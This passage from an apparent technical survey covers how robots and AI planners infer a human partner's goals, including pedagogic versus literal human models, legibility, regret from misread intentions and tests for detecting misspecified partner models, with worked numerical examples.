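- These actions cost nothing, meaning that the pair can still do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

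In such games, one informative move reveals the goal, so the planner can safely assume that all uncertainty will vanish after the current step. QMDP makes the same assumption, which is usually too optimistic. The algorithm checks both conditions, and its running time is proportional to the product of the number of goals, the number of actions available to the person, and the number available to the robot.

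The first condition is strict because it requires at least as many actions as goals. The Minecraft game has about 20,000 actions and 10^400 goals, so it can't be action-separable. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave games where one action fits several goals for future work.

### The risk of expecting people to teach

Expecting informative actions can backfire if people are not trying to be informative. In an example from Milli and Dragan (2019), *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, a robot watches someone walk and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person, who only pursues the goal, is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement. A pedagogic person, who chooses actions that teach the robot, would always take the grass to show that it's allowed.

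A literal robot assumes that people are literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that they are pedagogic. Suppose each robot starts with a 50% probability that grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. The literal robot lowers that probability to 1/3, while the pedagogic robot lowers it to 0. If the person was literal and grass is allowed, the pedagogic robot is wrongly certain that grass is forbidden.

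Milli and Dragan prove that in any game where both players share a payoff U, the four pairings rank as follows, with the person listed first:

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. The pedagogic robot is a best response to the pedagogic person, so no other robot does better with that person.
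2. The pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal person does, by definition.
3. The literal robot is a best response to the literal person, so no other robot does better with that person.

Misjudging people is therefore never worse for the literal robot than for the pedagogic one. In the block example, if people really want the low shape 20 percent of the time, the chances of building the right shape are:

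| Person | Robot | Right shape |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 100% |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 80% |
| Literal | Literal | 80% |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 60% |

The last pairing does worst because a literal person who wants the tall shape starts at the side half the time, and the pedagogic robot then builds the low one. With these numbers, the pedagogic robot is the better choice only if more than half of people are pedagogic.

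Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Participants moved through a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost participants 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible sets of rules. In one condition, participants were asked only to score points for themselves. In the other, they also earned points for how well a learner did after watching them. The robots had to work out the rules from each participant's path.

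As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, though this difference was not significant. In simulations where people followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better.

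One explanation is that people don't always teach when asked to. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 percent of people in the first condition, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 percent of those in the teaching condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

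Giving the pedagogic robot a more realistic model, which mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour, did not improve its guesses. Milli and Dragan show that a model can be better at predicting actions and still worse at inferring goals. In their example, one model assigns nine observed actions four times the probability that another does, but gives the true goals a lower combined probability (0.125 against 0.148). This can happen because the example assumes that both goals are equally likely, when one is twice as common in the data, and the second model's error about behaviour happens to compensate for this error in the prior.

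### Average performance and control

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that expects informative actions responds more strongly to what people do, which gives them more control even if its model of people is inaccurate. The block example supports this. Nobody can get the low shape when the robot is literal and the prior is 0.2, but if the robot is pedagogic, anyone who knows the convention can get either shape, and even a literal person who wants the low shape gets it.

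The reply doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares payoffs when the robot responds as well as possible to the people it expects, and that requires the right prior over their goals. If the robot starts with a 0.2 probability that a person wants the low shape, but more than a third of people do, the pedagogic robot does better even when everyone is literal.

Milli and Dragan show that expecting people to teach risks hurting average performance, and their data suggest that this risk is real. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that expecting people not to teach can leave them with no way to get what they want. They prove this for a narrow class of games and calculate it for one small example, without human participants. Neither study let people see how the robot responded and adjust to it, which is how they would learn a convention in practice.

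### Steering a partner towards a revealing choice

A planner doesn't have to wait for its partner to do something informative. Ghose and colleagues, whose robot wasted far fewer steps than Bayesian Delegation in a cooking task, achieved this by steering people towards what they call critical decision points. These are situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. To find them, the planner predicts the next action for each goal and adds up the differences between every pair of predictions:

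M(state) = Σ D(prediction for goal i, prediction for goal j)

Here D measures how much two probability distributions differ. A state is a critical decision point if M exceeds a chosen threshold. For the two robots at β = 1, the probability of a step towards A is 0.73 under one goal and 0.27 under the other, so the difference at a fork is 0.46. On a street that leads to both buildings, the difference is zero.

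In the cooking task, the robot favours steps that many recipes share. If salad and stew are both likely, it fetches the remaining ingredients and leaves the kale to the person, who then has to put it in either the bowl or the pan. To choose each step, the robot looks four actions ahead and considers the five most likely actions at each point. It scores the results on how useful they are across recipes and how much they would reveal about which recipe the person intends to make.

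With simulated people, the robot typically made its first correct guess within the first third of the task and its last wrong guess around the middle. This method took 0.70 extra steps on average. A robot that only tried to gain as much information as possible took 7.02, because it often chose steps that were informative but didn't help make the dish. A version that ignored earlier actions when looking for decision points took 9.46. In two demonstrations with a physical robot and one of the researchers as the cook, the method wasted one step in one and three in the other, while the alternatives wasted between seven and ten.

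The same idea works against an opponent. In a game of hide-and-seek, a robot seeker had to catch a hider who was following one of several routes. The hider evaded the seeker whenever it saw it, then returned to its route. The seeker therefore showed itself briefly to drive the hider towards a decision point, moved out of sight, and watched which way the hider went. In physical trials with a researcher steering the hider, the seeker needed 27 time steps on average to catch it. It took 24 steps longer when it only tried to get closer, and 39 longer when it explored at random.

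These experiments assume that people make no mistakes, keep the same goal and never wait. The last assumption matters most for cooking, where the robot does the general-purpose steps itself so that the person has to do something specific, but a real cook could wait instead.

### Making the planner's own goal readable

People often struggle to tell what an AI agent is trying to do. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) showed 300 people short sequences of moves on a grid and asked which of two goals each agent was heading for. When the agents did not choose moves to make their goals clear, people were right 55 to 60 percent of the time, little better than guessing.

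Part of the problem is that people don't expect optimal behaviour. In a separate experiment with 190 people, a model that assumed the shortest path predicted 45 percent of their moves, while one trained on human play predicted 79 percent. Yu and colleagues therefore modelled an observer who expects others to move as people do, and rewarded the agent for actions that helped this observer recognise its goal. People identified the goals of these agents much more accurately. The improvement was smaller when the modelled observer expected optimal behaviour.

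Being readable is only useful if the partner pays attention. Yu and colleagues tested this in a game where a person and an AI agent each choose between a star and a triangle, and score only if they reach the same shape. The table shows the average scores of three agents with simulated partners:

| Simulated partner | AI trained with copies of itself | AI that expects partners to ignore its goal | AI that expects partners to infer its goal |
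|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI's goal | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Infers the AI's goal | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The third agent does best with partners who try to infer its goal, but does worse than the second with partners who don't. To find out which kind of partner people are more like, Yu and colleagues recruited 400 people to play with these agents and two others. The third agent scored significantly higher than all the others, so enough people were trying to infer its goal for its signals to help.

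On one map, this agent first moved up, which made clear it was going to the star, and 10 of 12 people went there too. The agent trained with copies of itself moved down, which left its goal unclear, and only 5 of 13 people matched its choice. On another map, most of the agents waited for the person to show a preference first, and their scores barely differed.

An engineer may not be able to retrain an agent to make its intentions clear. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) left the agent unchanged and trained a separate network on recordings of its games. During play, the screen showed the network's prediction of the agent's next three actions.

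They tested this with 87 people playing *Overcooked*, some of whom saw no predictions or random ones. The trained predictions raised scores in four of the five kitchens, even though only 60 to 87 percent of the predicted actions were correct, depending on the kitchen and the agent. Random predictions did not help, so the improvement didn't come from the display itself. In the fifth kitchen the work divided naturally into two areas, so the players rarely got in each other's way and had little to gain from predictions.

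### Requesting several moves at once

Agents that can communicate can also tell each other what they want. *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies this with *Gnomes at Night*, a game in which two players take turns moving one token through a maze. Each player sees different walls and can make only the moves that their own walls allow. Before handing over control, a player can mark a sequence of squares to show where they want their partner to move the token. The paper calls this sequence an intent, although it is a request.

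Their planner searches through possible future moves and adds a bonus for reaching each marked square. For square i in a sequence of m, the bonus is λ^(m − i), where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ = 0.9 and the partner marks three squares, the bonuses are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Each move carries a penalty of 1, so a bonus can at most cancel the penalty for one move. The planner therefore tends to follow the request but will skip some squares if it finds a much shorter way to the last one.

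The planner also has to learn where its partner's walls are by watching the partner's moves. A move through a gap is strong evidence that the gap exists, but the lack of such a move is only weak evidence of a wall, because the partner may not have tried to go that way.

In the main experiment, 18 students each played with three different agents in the same maze. They played three combinations of start and goal with each agent, for a total of 54 games per agent:

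| Agent | Games won | Median moves | Median changes of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the shortest path it can find | 38.9% | 104.5 | 38.5 |
| Uses only the next requested square | 51.9% | 114.5 | 31.5 |
| Uses the whole request | 57.4% | 103 | 26.5 |

The last two agents' win totals differ by three games out of 54, which is weak evidence that longer requests are better. The agent that used a single square also treated it only as a tie-breaker between equally good moves, so request length was not the only difference between them. Simulations without people give a cleaner comparison: a planner with a bonus for only the first square needed 46.3 moves on average, and one with bonuses for the whole sequence needed 44.2.

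Participants found the agent that used whole requests less frustrating and more satisfying to play with, but were annoyed when it seemed to ignore the path they had marked. Some also marked the squares around a closed room to show that they were trapped, a use the designers had not planned. The planner receives a bonus for every marked square it reaches, so it would have treated this as a request to go there.

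## What a misread intention costs

A misreading like the one in *Gnomes at Night* may waste many moves or none, depending on whether it changes the planner's choice and, if so, how much worse the new choice is.

### Four kinds of error

A planner can have the right list of goals but assign them the wrong probabilities, perhaps because of a poor prior. The partner's goal may also be missing from the list, and tracking uncertainty does not help in that case. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) explains that the usual methods assume one of their hypotheses is correct and estimate only which one.

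Even with a complete list, the planner can have a wrong model of how goals lead to actions, such as a β that is too high. Or it can be wrong about what the partner sees or believes, and so misinterpret actions that make sense from the partner's point of view. Each of these errors can send the planner to building B when it should have gone to A:

| Error | Example | Planner gets | Could have got |
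|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong probabilities | The planner gives A a probability of 0.8, but the partner wants B | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Missing goal | The partner flies to an unlisted charging station near A, and the planner decides it wants A | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Wrong model of behaviour | The partner wants B but takes a random first step towards A, and the planner assumes β = 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Wrong view of the partner's beliefs | The partner wants B, wrongly thinks the direct street is closed, and sets off towards A | 0.2 | 1.0 |

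The missing goal does the least damage here because the planner is still alone at B.

### When a wrong probability matters

If the planner believes with probability 0.8 that its partner wants A, it goes to B. If the partner actually wants B, the planner gets 0.2 instead of 1.0, a regret of 0.8. The opposite mistake, going to A and finding the partner there, has half the regret because the planner gets 0.4 instead of 0.8.

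One bad result doesn't show that the belief was wrong. If a partner wants A 80 percent of the time and B the other 20 percent, a planner that knows this does best by going to B, but still has an average regret of 0.16. The loss due to the error itself is the difference between the planner's average payoff and the average payoff it would have received using the correct probability, q.

If the planner's belief and q are on the same side of 2/3, the planner makes the right choice and the error costs nothing. If they are on opposite sides, the average loss is the difference between the two buildings' true expected utilities, 1.2 × |q − 2/3|. For example:

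| Planner's belief in A | Correct probability | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.34 |

The largest error in the table, in the first row, causes no loss. Small errors that cross the threshold cause little loss, because the two buildings are almost equally good near it.

The same reasoning applies to false beliefs. In the earlier example of the closed street, a planner that ignores the possibility that its partner has a false belief gives A a probability of 0.27 after one step instead of 0.33. The planner goes to A either way, so it loses nothing.

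Small errors are more dangerous when the stakes are high. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 100 and stopping carries a penalty of 2. A car that estimates a 1 percent chance of a pedestrian stepping out will drive on. If the real chance is 3 percent, driving on has an average penalty of 3, so an error of two percentage points leaves the car 1 worse off on average than if it had stopped.

### Wrong models of behaviour

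Suppose the partner's first step is random but the planner assumes β = 2. After a step towards A, the planner's belief that the partner is heading for A rises to 0.88, so the planner goes to B. The correct probability is still 0.5, so the planner gets 0.5 on average instead of the 0.7 it would get by going to A, a loss of 0.2. After a step towards B, the planner goes to A, which is the right choice, and loses nothing. The two steps are equally likely, so the average loss is 0.1.

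With an even prior, one step towards A takes the belief past 2/3 if e^β is greater than 2, which means β greater than 0.69. After one step, then, all assumed values above 0.69 lead to the same choices, and so do all values below it. The planner's average payoffs are:

| Partner's true β | Planner assumes β below 0.69 | Planner assumes β above 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
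| 1 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The biggest loss in the table, 0.13, comes from setting β too low for a reliable partner. But of the two errors, only setting β too high can make a planner do worse than if it hadn't watched its partner at all.

A wrong β makes the evidence for a goal look stronger or weaker than it is. With an even prior, it cannot change which goal looks more likely, but a wrong assumption about how people choose can. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of someone who plans at most four steps ahead and walks to a small reward because a larger one is too far away to consider. A robot that assumes the person is noisily rational concludes that the smaller reward must be worth almost as much as the larger one. In the paper's simulations, people's biases did much more harm when the robot mistook them for noisy rationality than when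 it knew about them.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny error in the model of how a person acts can be enough to ruin the inference about what they want. When actions vary continuously, for any set of observed actions there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose preferences the learner gets badly wrong. This person is contrived, though, since they depart from the model at precisely the actions the learner happened to observe.

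Hong and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, that the average squared error in the inferred preferences is at most proportional to the error in the learner's model of how people behave. The proof assumes, roughly, that once an action starts to lose its appeal as a preference grows stronger, it doesn't regain that appeal as the preference grows further. In one of their tests, ten people tried to land a simulated spacecraft and often crashed because they didn't allow enough for gravity. The closer the learner's model was to the way these people flew, the better the learner inferred where they were trying to land.

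Skalse and Abate (2024) are less optimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from a model before the error in the inferred preferences exceeds a given limit, and conclude that very mild departures can lead to very large errors. Both works measure errors in the inferred preferences, which do not necessarily change what a planner does.

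A planner can also misjudge why its partner acts. One such mistake is expecting people to teach when they don't, which Milli and Dragan proved is at least as harmful as expecting them not to teach when they do. Another is misjudging how deeply the partner reasons. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents built on language models in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*. Each agent reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2, and agents above level 0 assumed that their partner was exactly one level below them.

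In one game, two agents repeatedly chose between options A and B and scored 5 points each whenever their choices differed. Matched pairs, whose agents were one level apart, earned the maximum of 75 points. All other pairs scored zero because both agents made the same mistake in every round, even though each could see its partner's previous choice. When the agents could see how often their partner had chosen each option, the mismatched pairs still averaged 0 to 22 points. In a version of *Overcooked*, matched pairs took 44 to 51 steps and mismatched pairs took 84 to 100, with a limit of 100. These are extreme cases, since agents that spread their belief over several levels, or revised it, would not repeat the mistake as consistently.

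### A bound for a single choice

For a single decision, a short argument limits how much a wrong belief can cost. Let p be the correct probabilities of the partner's goals and p̂ the planner's beliefs. Let a be the option the planner chooses and a* the one it should have chosen. Its loss is u(a*; p) − u(a; p), which can also be written as the sum of three differences:

[u(a*; p) − u(a*; p̂)] + [u(a*; p̂) − u(a; p̂)] + [u(a; p̂) − u(a; p)]

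The middle difference is never positive, because the planner chose a as the best option under p̂. Each of the others is the change in one option's utility when the probabilities change. Moving some probability from one goal to another changes an option's utility by at most the amount moved times the payoff range, meaning the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. The amount moved is half the sum of the absolute errors, since that sum counts it once where it leaves and once where it arrives. Adding the two halves gives

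loss ≤ Σ |p̂ − p| × payoff range

When the planner gives A a probability of 0.8 and the partner wants B, its probabilities for A and B are each off by 0.8. Payoffs range from 0.2 to 1.0, a spread of 0.8. The bound is therefore 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28, while the actual loss is 0.48 − 0.16 + 0.48 = 0.8. The bound is too high partly because it drops the middle term, −0.16, and partly because neither building's payoff varies by more than 0.6.

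A limit of 1.28 is uninformative because it exceeds the payoff range, which is the most any choice can lose. The bound becomes informative when the errors are small. For example, with a belief of 0.7 and a correct probability of 0.6, the bound is 0.16 and the actual loss is 0.08.

### Errors over many steps

In a longer task, a wrong prediction can lead the planner into a situation where it makes further mistakes. Hoang and Low prove a bound for I-POMDP Lite, their planner that predicts the other agent's actions from a fixed table. They define the prediction error, ε, as the largest gap between the predicted and true probability of any action in any state. After n steps of planning, the loss is at most

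2ε × |V| × R_max × [γ^(n−1) + (1 / (1 − γ)) × (1 + 3γ|O| / (1 − γ))]

where |V| is the number of actions the other agent has, |O| is the number of different observations the planner can receive, and R_max is the highest reward.

Better predictions lower the bound on the loss proportionally, but they don't necessarily improve performance proportionally, as Hoang and Low say they do. The bound can also be far too high to be useful. Suppose the prediction error ε is 0.1, the other agent has three actions, the planner has eight possible observations, γ is 0.95 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. For a long plan, the bound allows a loss of about 5,480, but no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The prediction error would have to be below 0.0004 for the bound to be informative. The theorem therefore guarantees that the loss vanishes as predictions become perfect, but not that it is small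 for realistic errors.

Most of the 5,480 comes from dividing by 1 − γ twice, which multiplies the error by 400. I-POMDP Lite uses its predictions both to value actions and to estimate its current state, so a wrong prediction can affect its choices long afterwards.

*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) proves a simpler bound for tasks that last T steps. If the planner uses the best policy for the partner it expects, its regret with the real partner is at most about ε × T² × the largest reward. Here ε is the sum of the absolute errors in the partner's predicted action probabilities, in the state where that sum is largest. T is squared because an unexpected action at any step can change the rewards at all later steps.

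If each of three action probabilities is off by at most 0.1, then ε is at most 0.2. Over 20 steps with rewards of up to 1, the bound then allows a loss of up to 80, which is more than the maximum total reward of 20. With ε at 0.01, it allows a loss of up to 4, so the bound can be informative when predictions are good.

Both bounds cover the worst task and the worst possible pattern of errors, so they don't predict what a typical error costs.

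### Misjudging what others can see

Hoang and Low measured how much one type of error hurts performance in a simulated zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The game had ten states and three actions per player. Players with limited sight received imperfect observations, and four of the states formed two look-alike pairs. Each match lasted 40 rounds, with a discount factor of 0.95 per round.

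One planner, a full I-POMDP, expected an opponent with limited sight. The other, I-POMDP Lite, expected an opponent that always knew the exact state. Each planner met both kinds of opponent, and both opponents treated the planner as if it acted at random. The table shows average scores over 1,000 matches:

| Planner | Steps planned ahead | Opponent with limited sight | Opponent with full sight |
|---|---|---|---|
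| I-POMDP | 2 | 13.33 | −37.88 |
| I-POMDP Lite | 1 | 15.22 | 15.18 |
| I-POMDP Lite | 10 | 17.43 | 24.67 |

The I-POMDP planner lost heavily when it underestimated how well its opponent could see. I-POMDP Lite won comfortably while planning only one step ahead, so the I-POMDP planner's two-step limit, imposed by the computer's memory, doesn't explain the loss.

I-POMDP Lite overestimated how much its opponent could see, yet it scored at least as well as the planner with the correct model. Hoang and Low attribute this to I-POMDP Lite's longer planning horizon and to observations accurate enough that the actual opponent acted much like the modeled one.

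In a second version of the game, every state had its own observation, which was at least 80 percent reliable. The I-POMDP planner still lost to the opponent with full sight, but by only 9.62. This is consistent with Hoang and Low's explanation, because better observations leave less difference between limited and full sight. When an opponent saw the exact state in only some rounds, the I-POMDP planner did worse the more such rounds there were.

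It isn't always safer to overrate what others can see, though. In the tiger game, a planner that makes this assumption keeps listening forever.

People may also be unaware of some of their options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed a cheaper, plainer packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

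Freedman and colleagues simulated five kinds of mismatch between a person's real options and those a robot thought they had. They measured regret against a robot that knew the real ones. The median regret was zero for every kind, because the robot's beliefs often did not shift enough to change its route. The average was much higher for one kind, in which the person lacked the best option and the real and assumed options each included some that the other did not.

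In another example, a simulated person walked through lava because they considered only routes that ended at a goal square, although another route avoided the lava. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected the safe route, so it learned badly wrong preferences. In the worst case, the best option a person has is the worst of the options the robot assumes they have, and the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants.

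A robot that works with people doesn't have to correct every false belief they hold. In *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (2022), the robot communicates only enough to correct the false beliefs that would change a person's plan or the effect of one of their actions.

### Types that never finish the task

Most of the losses so far have come from a single wrong choice or a lower score, but a planner with the wrong types can also fail to complete its task. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with a planner that must match its partner's action once. The partner plays L, R, L, R and so on. If the only type the planner considers plays R, L, R, L, the planner chooses the opposite action from its partner in every round. It never succeeds, but it always expects to succeed in the current round. More observations don't help because the planner has no other type to consider.

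Wrong types don't always have this effect. Suppose the planner instead considers two types, one that always plays R and one that repeats L, R, R. Each is wrong in about half the rounds. But both predict R in the second round, so the planner plays R and finishes the task by then, whatever it believes about the two types.

Albrecht and colleagues call a set of types critical if the planner can get permanently stuck in a group of situations without finishing the task, even though in each situation some action has a chance of leading to completion, both in reality and by the planner's own estimate. An engineer can avoid this in the long run by adding a type that learns from the partner's actions. In the example, any standard learning method would eventually discover the L, R, L, R pattern, and the planner's belief would shift to it.

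They then compare a planner that has the wrong types with an informed planner that always knows the true ones. If the only reward is for completing the task and the wrong types are not critical, the following conditions are sufficient:

| If the informed planner has | The misinformed planner has the same if it |
|---|---|
| Some chance of finishing | Takes only actions that could really lead to completion |
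| Certainty of finishing | Enters only states that the informed planner might also enter |
| A given probability of finishing | Takes only actions that the informed planner might also take |

The last guarantee is exact only without discounting. With discounting, the informed planner may assign the same value to a fast, risky action and a slow, safe one, so the two planners' chances of finishing can differ.

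The strongest guarantee is that both planners are equally likely to finish within any given time. This holds if one can group the states so that both planners always move between groups with the same probabilities. Such a grouping is called a probabilistic bisimulation, and existing software methods can test for it efficiently. The test requires knowing the partner's true type, so an engineer can use it to check a planner against likely partners, but the planner can't use it with a partner whose type it doesn't know.

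### Choosing with the worst partner in mind

A planner with no reliable information about its partner can try to limit its regret instead of trusting a belief, but it cannot avoid regret completely. *ROTATE* (2025) gives the example of one teammate that always fetches the first of two objects and another that always fetches the second, where any policy has some regret with at least one of them. In the two-robot example, always going to A risks a regret of 0.4 and always going to B risks 0.8. Choosing A with probability two-thirds, and B otherwise, limits the average regret to 0.27, whichever building the partner wants.

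Villin and colleagues apply this idea to training. While the agent learns, their method keeps shifting the mix of training partners towards those that are worst for its current policy. "Worst" can mean the partners with whom the agent earns least or those with whom it has the most regret. The table shows scores in a cooking game with partners the agents had not met in training:

| Training method | Average score | Score with worst partner | Largest regret |
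|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on partners with the lowest payoff | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Focus on partners with the highest regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| All partners equally often | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
| Copies of itself only | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 |

Preparing for difficult partners raised the average score as well as the worst one. Caution can't fully explain this, because the first method also had a higher average than the third with the training partners (266.9 against 209.7). The third method trains with all partners equally often, which directly optimizes that average, so the first method must also have made learning easier.

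Preparing for the worst can also make an agent miss opportunities. Villin and colleagues trained agents to play three rounds of Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The agent trained to maximize its lowest payoff learned to defect most of the time. It never scored less than 3, but its regret was as high as 9 because it had not learned to respond to a partner willing to cooperate. The agent trained to minimize its highest regret could score as little as 2.26 with the training partners, but its regret with them never exceeded 3.79. With new partners, its regret reached 4.35.

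### Wrong guesses in a shared workspace

Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, looked for situations where a robot arm and a person work badly together. The person must label three boxes and the robot must stamp them, but they can't both work on the same box at once. The robot infers which box the person is reaching for and heads for a different one. An algorithm varied the boxes' positions to find the slowest scenarios across a wide range of cases, including different levels of confidence by the robot in a wrong box. Bhatt and colleagues then recreated four of the simulated scenarios with a real arm and a person who copied the simulated movements.

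In one of the generated scenarios, the robot gave a probability of 0.9 to the wrong box. The person's path to the box they wanted ran close to another box, and the robot slowed down because it expected them to stop at the nearer one. Once the person had passed, the robot carried on to the nearer box. The whole task took 77 seconds, which was about average for the generated scenarios.

In another case, the robot set off for the nearest box because it thought the person was probably going elsewhere. The person was going to the same box, and by the time the robot recognised this, it had to travel back to a different one. That box was far away, so the delay was long.

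The robot could also be slow without misreading anyone's intent. In a third scenario, it never gave a wrong box a probability above 0.3, but its arm came close to hitting itself or reaching a joint limit, so it had to stop and plan a new movement. In the fourth, the pair worked smoothly until only one box remained and both needed it.

Bhatt and colleagues selected these scenarios from a search for failures, so the scenarios don't show how often each problem occurs. They also searched for scenarios where the team worked quickly. In one, the boxes were far enough apart for the robot to infer the person's goals fairly well, and the pair finished in 38 seconds. In another, the boxes were close together and the robot gave a wrong box a probability of up to 0.8. The pair still finished in 31 seconds, because the robot could quickly switch to a different box once the person had started work.

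## Detecting a misreading and recovering from it

A planner that has misread its partner can be as confident as one that is right. Bayes' rule only compares the candidate goals with each other, so one of them can approach certainty even if they all fit the partner's behavior badly.

Suppose the planner considers only buildings A and B, but its partner is flying north to the unlisted charging station. A robot heading for A would step north 10 percent of the time, and one heading for B 5 percent of the time, so each step north doubles the odds of A. After ten steps north, a planner that started at 50–50 gives A a probability of 99.9 percent. But a robot heading for A would take ten steps north in a row only once in ten billion tries.

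To detect a misreading, the planner has to compare what it saw with what the hypothesised type would typically do. An improbable sequence of actions doesn't prove a misreading by itself. If a partner picks uniformly at random among 20 actions, every sequence of ten actions has a probability of about one in ten trillion, even under a perfect model of that partner.

The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes earlier agents that scored their predictions by comparing the predicted probabilities with how often the partner took each action over a recent window. Albrecht and colleagues argue that overall frequencies are not enough when the predictions change from round to round, and that it is unclear how large a gap should count as a failure.

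### Testing a type against its own predictions

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, address both problems with a statistical test. After each of the partner's actions, the planner

1. draws an action that the hypothesised type might have taken in the same situation, and adds it to a simulated sequence,
2. scores the observed and simulated sequences on how well they fit the type, and takes the difference,
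3. extends another 50 or so simulated sequences in the same way, to learn how large this difference tends to be when the type is correct,
4. fits a curve to the simulated differences,
5. rejects the type if the curve's height at the observed difference is less than 1 percent of its peak.

One of their scores divides the probability of the action taken by the probability of the type's most likely action, and averages the result over time. Suppose a robot heading for A steps towards A 80 percent of the time, towards B 10 percent and north 10 percent. A step towards A then scores 1 and a step north scores 0.125. A robot really heading for A would average about 0.83, while the one flying to the charging station averages 0.125.

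The fitted curve is a bell curve that can lean to one side, because the differences are often lopsided in the first rounds. Comparing heights is easier than calculating the usual p-value, and also stricter. An ordinary bell curve falls to 1 percent of its peak height about three standard deviations from the centre, where the usual p-value is about 0.002.

The planner can test a single type, or merge all its types into one, weighted by their current probabilities, and test its whole belief.

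In the main experiment, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 rounds each, half with a correct hypothesis and half with a wrong one. The agents' action probabilities were random and changed every round. The test made the right decision in close to 100 percent of rounds with most combinations of scores, whether the agents had 2, 10 or 20 actions. With 20 actions and 100 simulated sequences, each round took less than 1 millisecond on average, or less than 10 milliseconds when the planner refitted the curve.

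These averages can hide long delays. A test that is right 99 percent of the time over 10,000 rounds could still be wrong for the first 100, which is longer than many robot tasks last. With one pair of scores, the test needed much more evidence to reject wrong types as the number of actions grew. With a score based only on overall action frequencies, it rarely rejected them, because the frequencies of any two random behaviours eventually look the same.

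The test also performed poorly on agents that adapted to the planner. It usually kept correct types but often failed to reject wrong ones. For example, a planner that never defects cannot find out whether its partner would retaliate. Detection improved when the planner acted at random, since this exposed more of the partner's behaviour, but it remained fairly poor for neural networks, some of which had almost identical action probabilities. Such small differences may not matter, but how a partner would react to an untested action can, because the planner relies on its prediction of that reaction when deciding whether to try something new.

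### Letting confidence fall

A rejected type leaves the planner without a replacement. One remedy is to treat the rationality parameter β as unknown, so that odd behaviour lowers the planner's confidence in every goal. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, interpret β as a measure of how well the model explains a person, and not of how rational the person is. The planner updates goals and values of β together:

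P(goal, β | action) ∝ P(action | goal, β) × P(goal, β)

In the charging station example, suppose the planner initially gives a 10 percent probability to β = 0, where all three directions are equally likely whatever the goal. The partner then flies north:

| Steps north | Heading for A | Heading for B | Neither goal explains it (β = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
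| 2 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

If the planner had kept β fixed, three steps would have raised its belief in A to 0.89, and it would have gone to B for a payoff of 0.8. With β unknown, it splits the 0.88 probability evenly between the buildings, so its total belief in A is only 0.55. It therefore goes to A, where it gets 1.0 because the partner is at neither building.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated flying robot. When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew, inferring β made little difference. When they walked around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the robot that inferred β usually kept further away from them than robots with a fixed high or low β, and reached its destination sooner. When people headed for an unlisted goal, it kept about the same distance as the other robots but finished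 several seconds faster. The recorded people could not react to the robot, so the tests don't show how people and the robot would have adjusted to each other.

About ten values of β were enough, so the method needs little computation. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* suggests averaging over β when choosing a plan, which takes less computation than solving a POMDP with both the goal and β hidden. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), a low β widens the range of human actions that the robot guards against.

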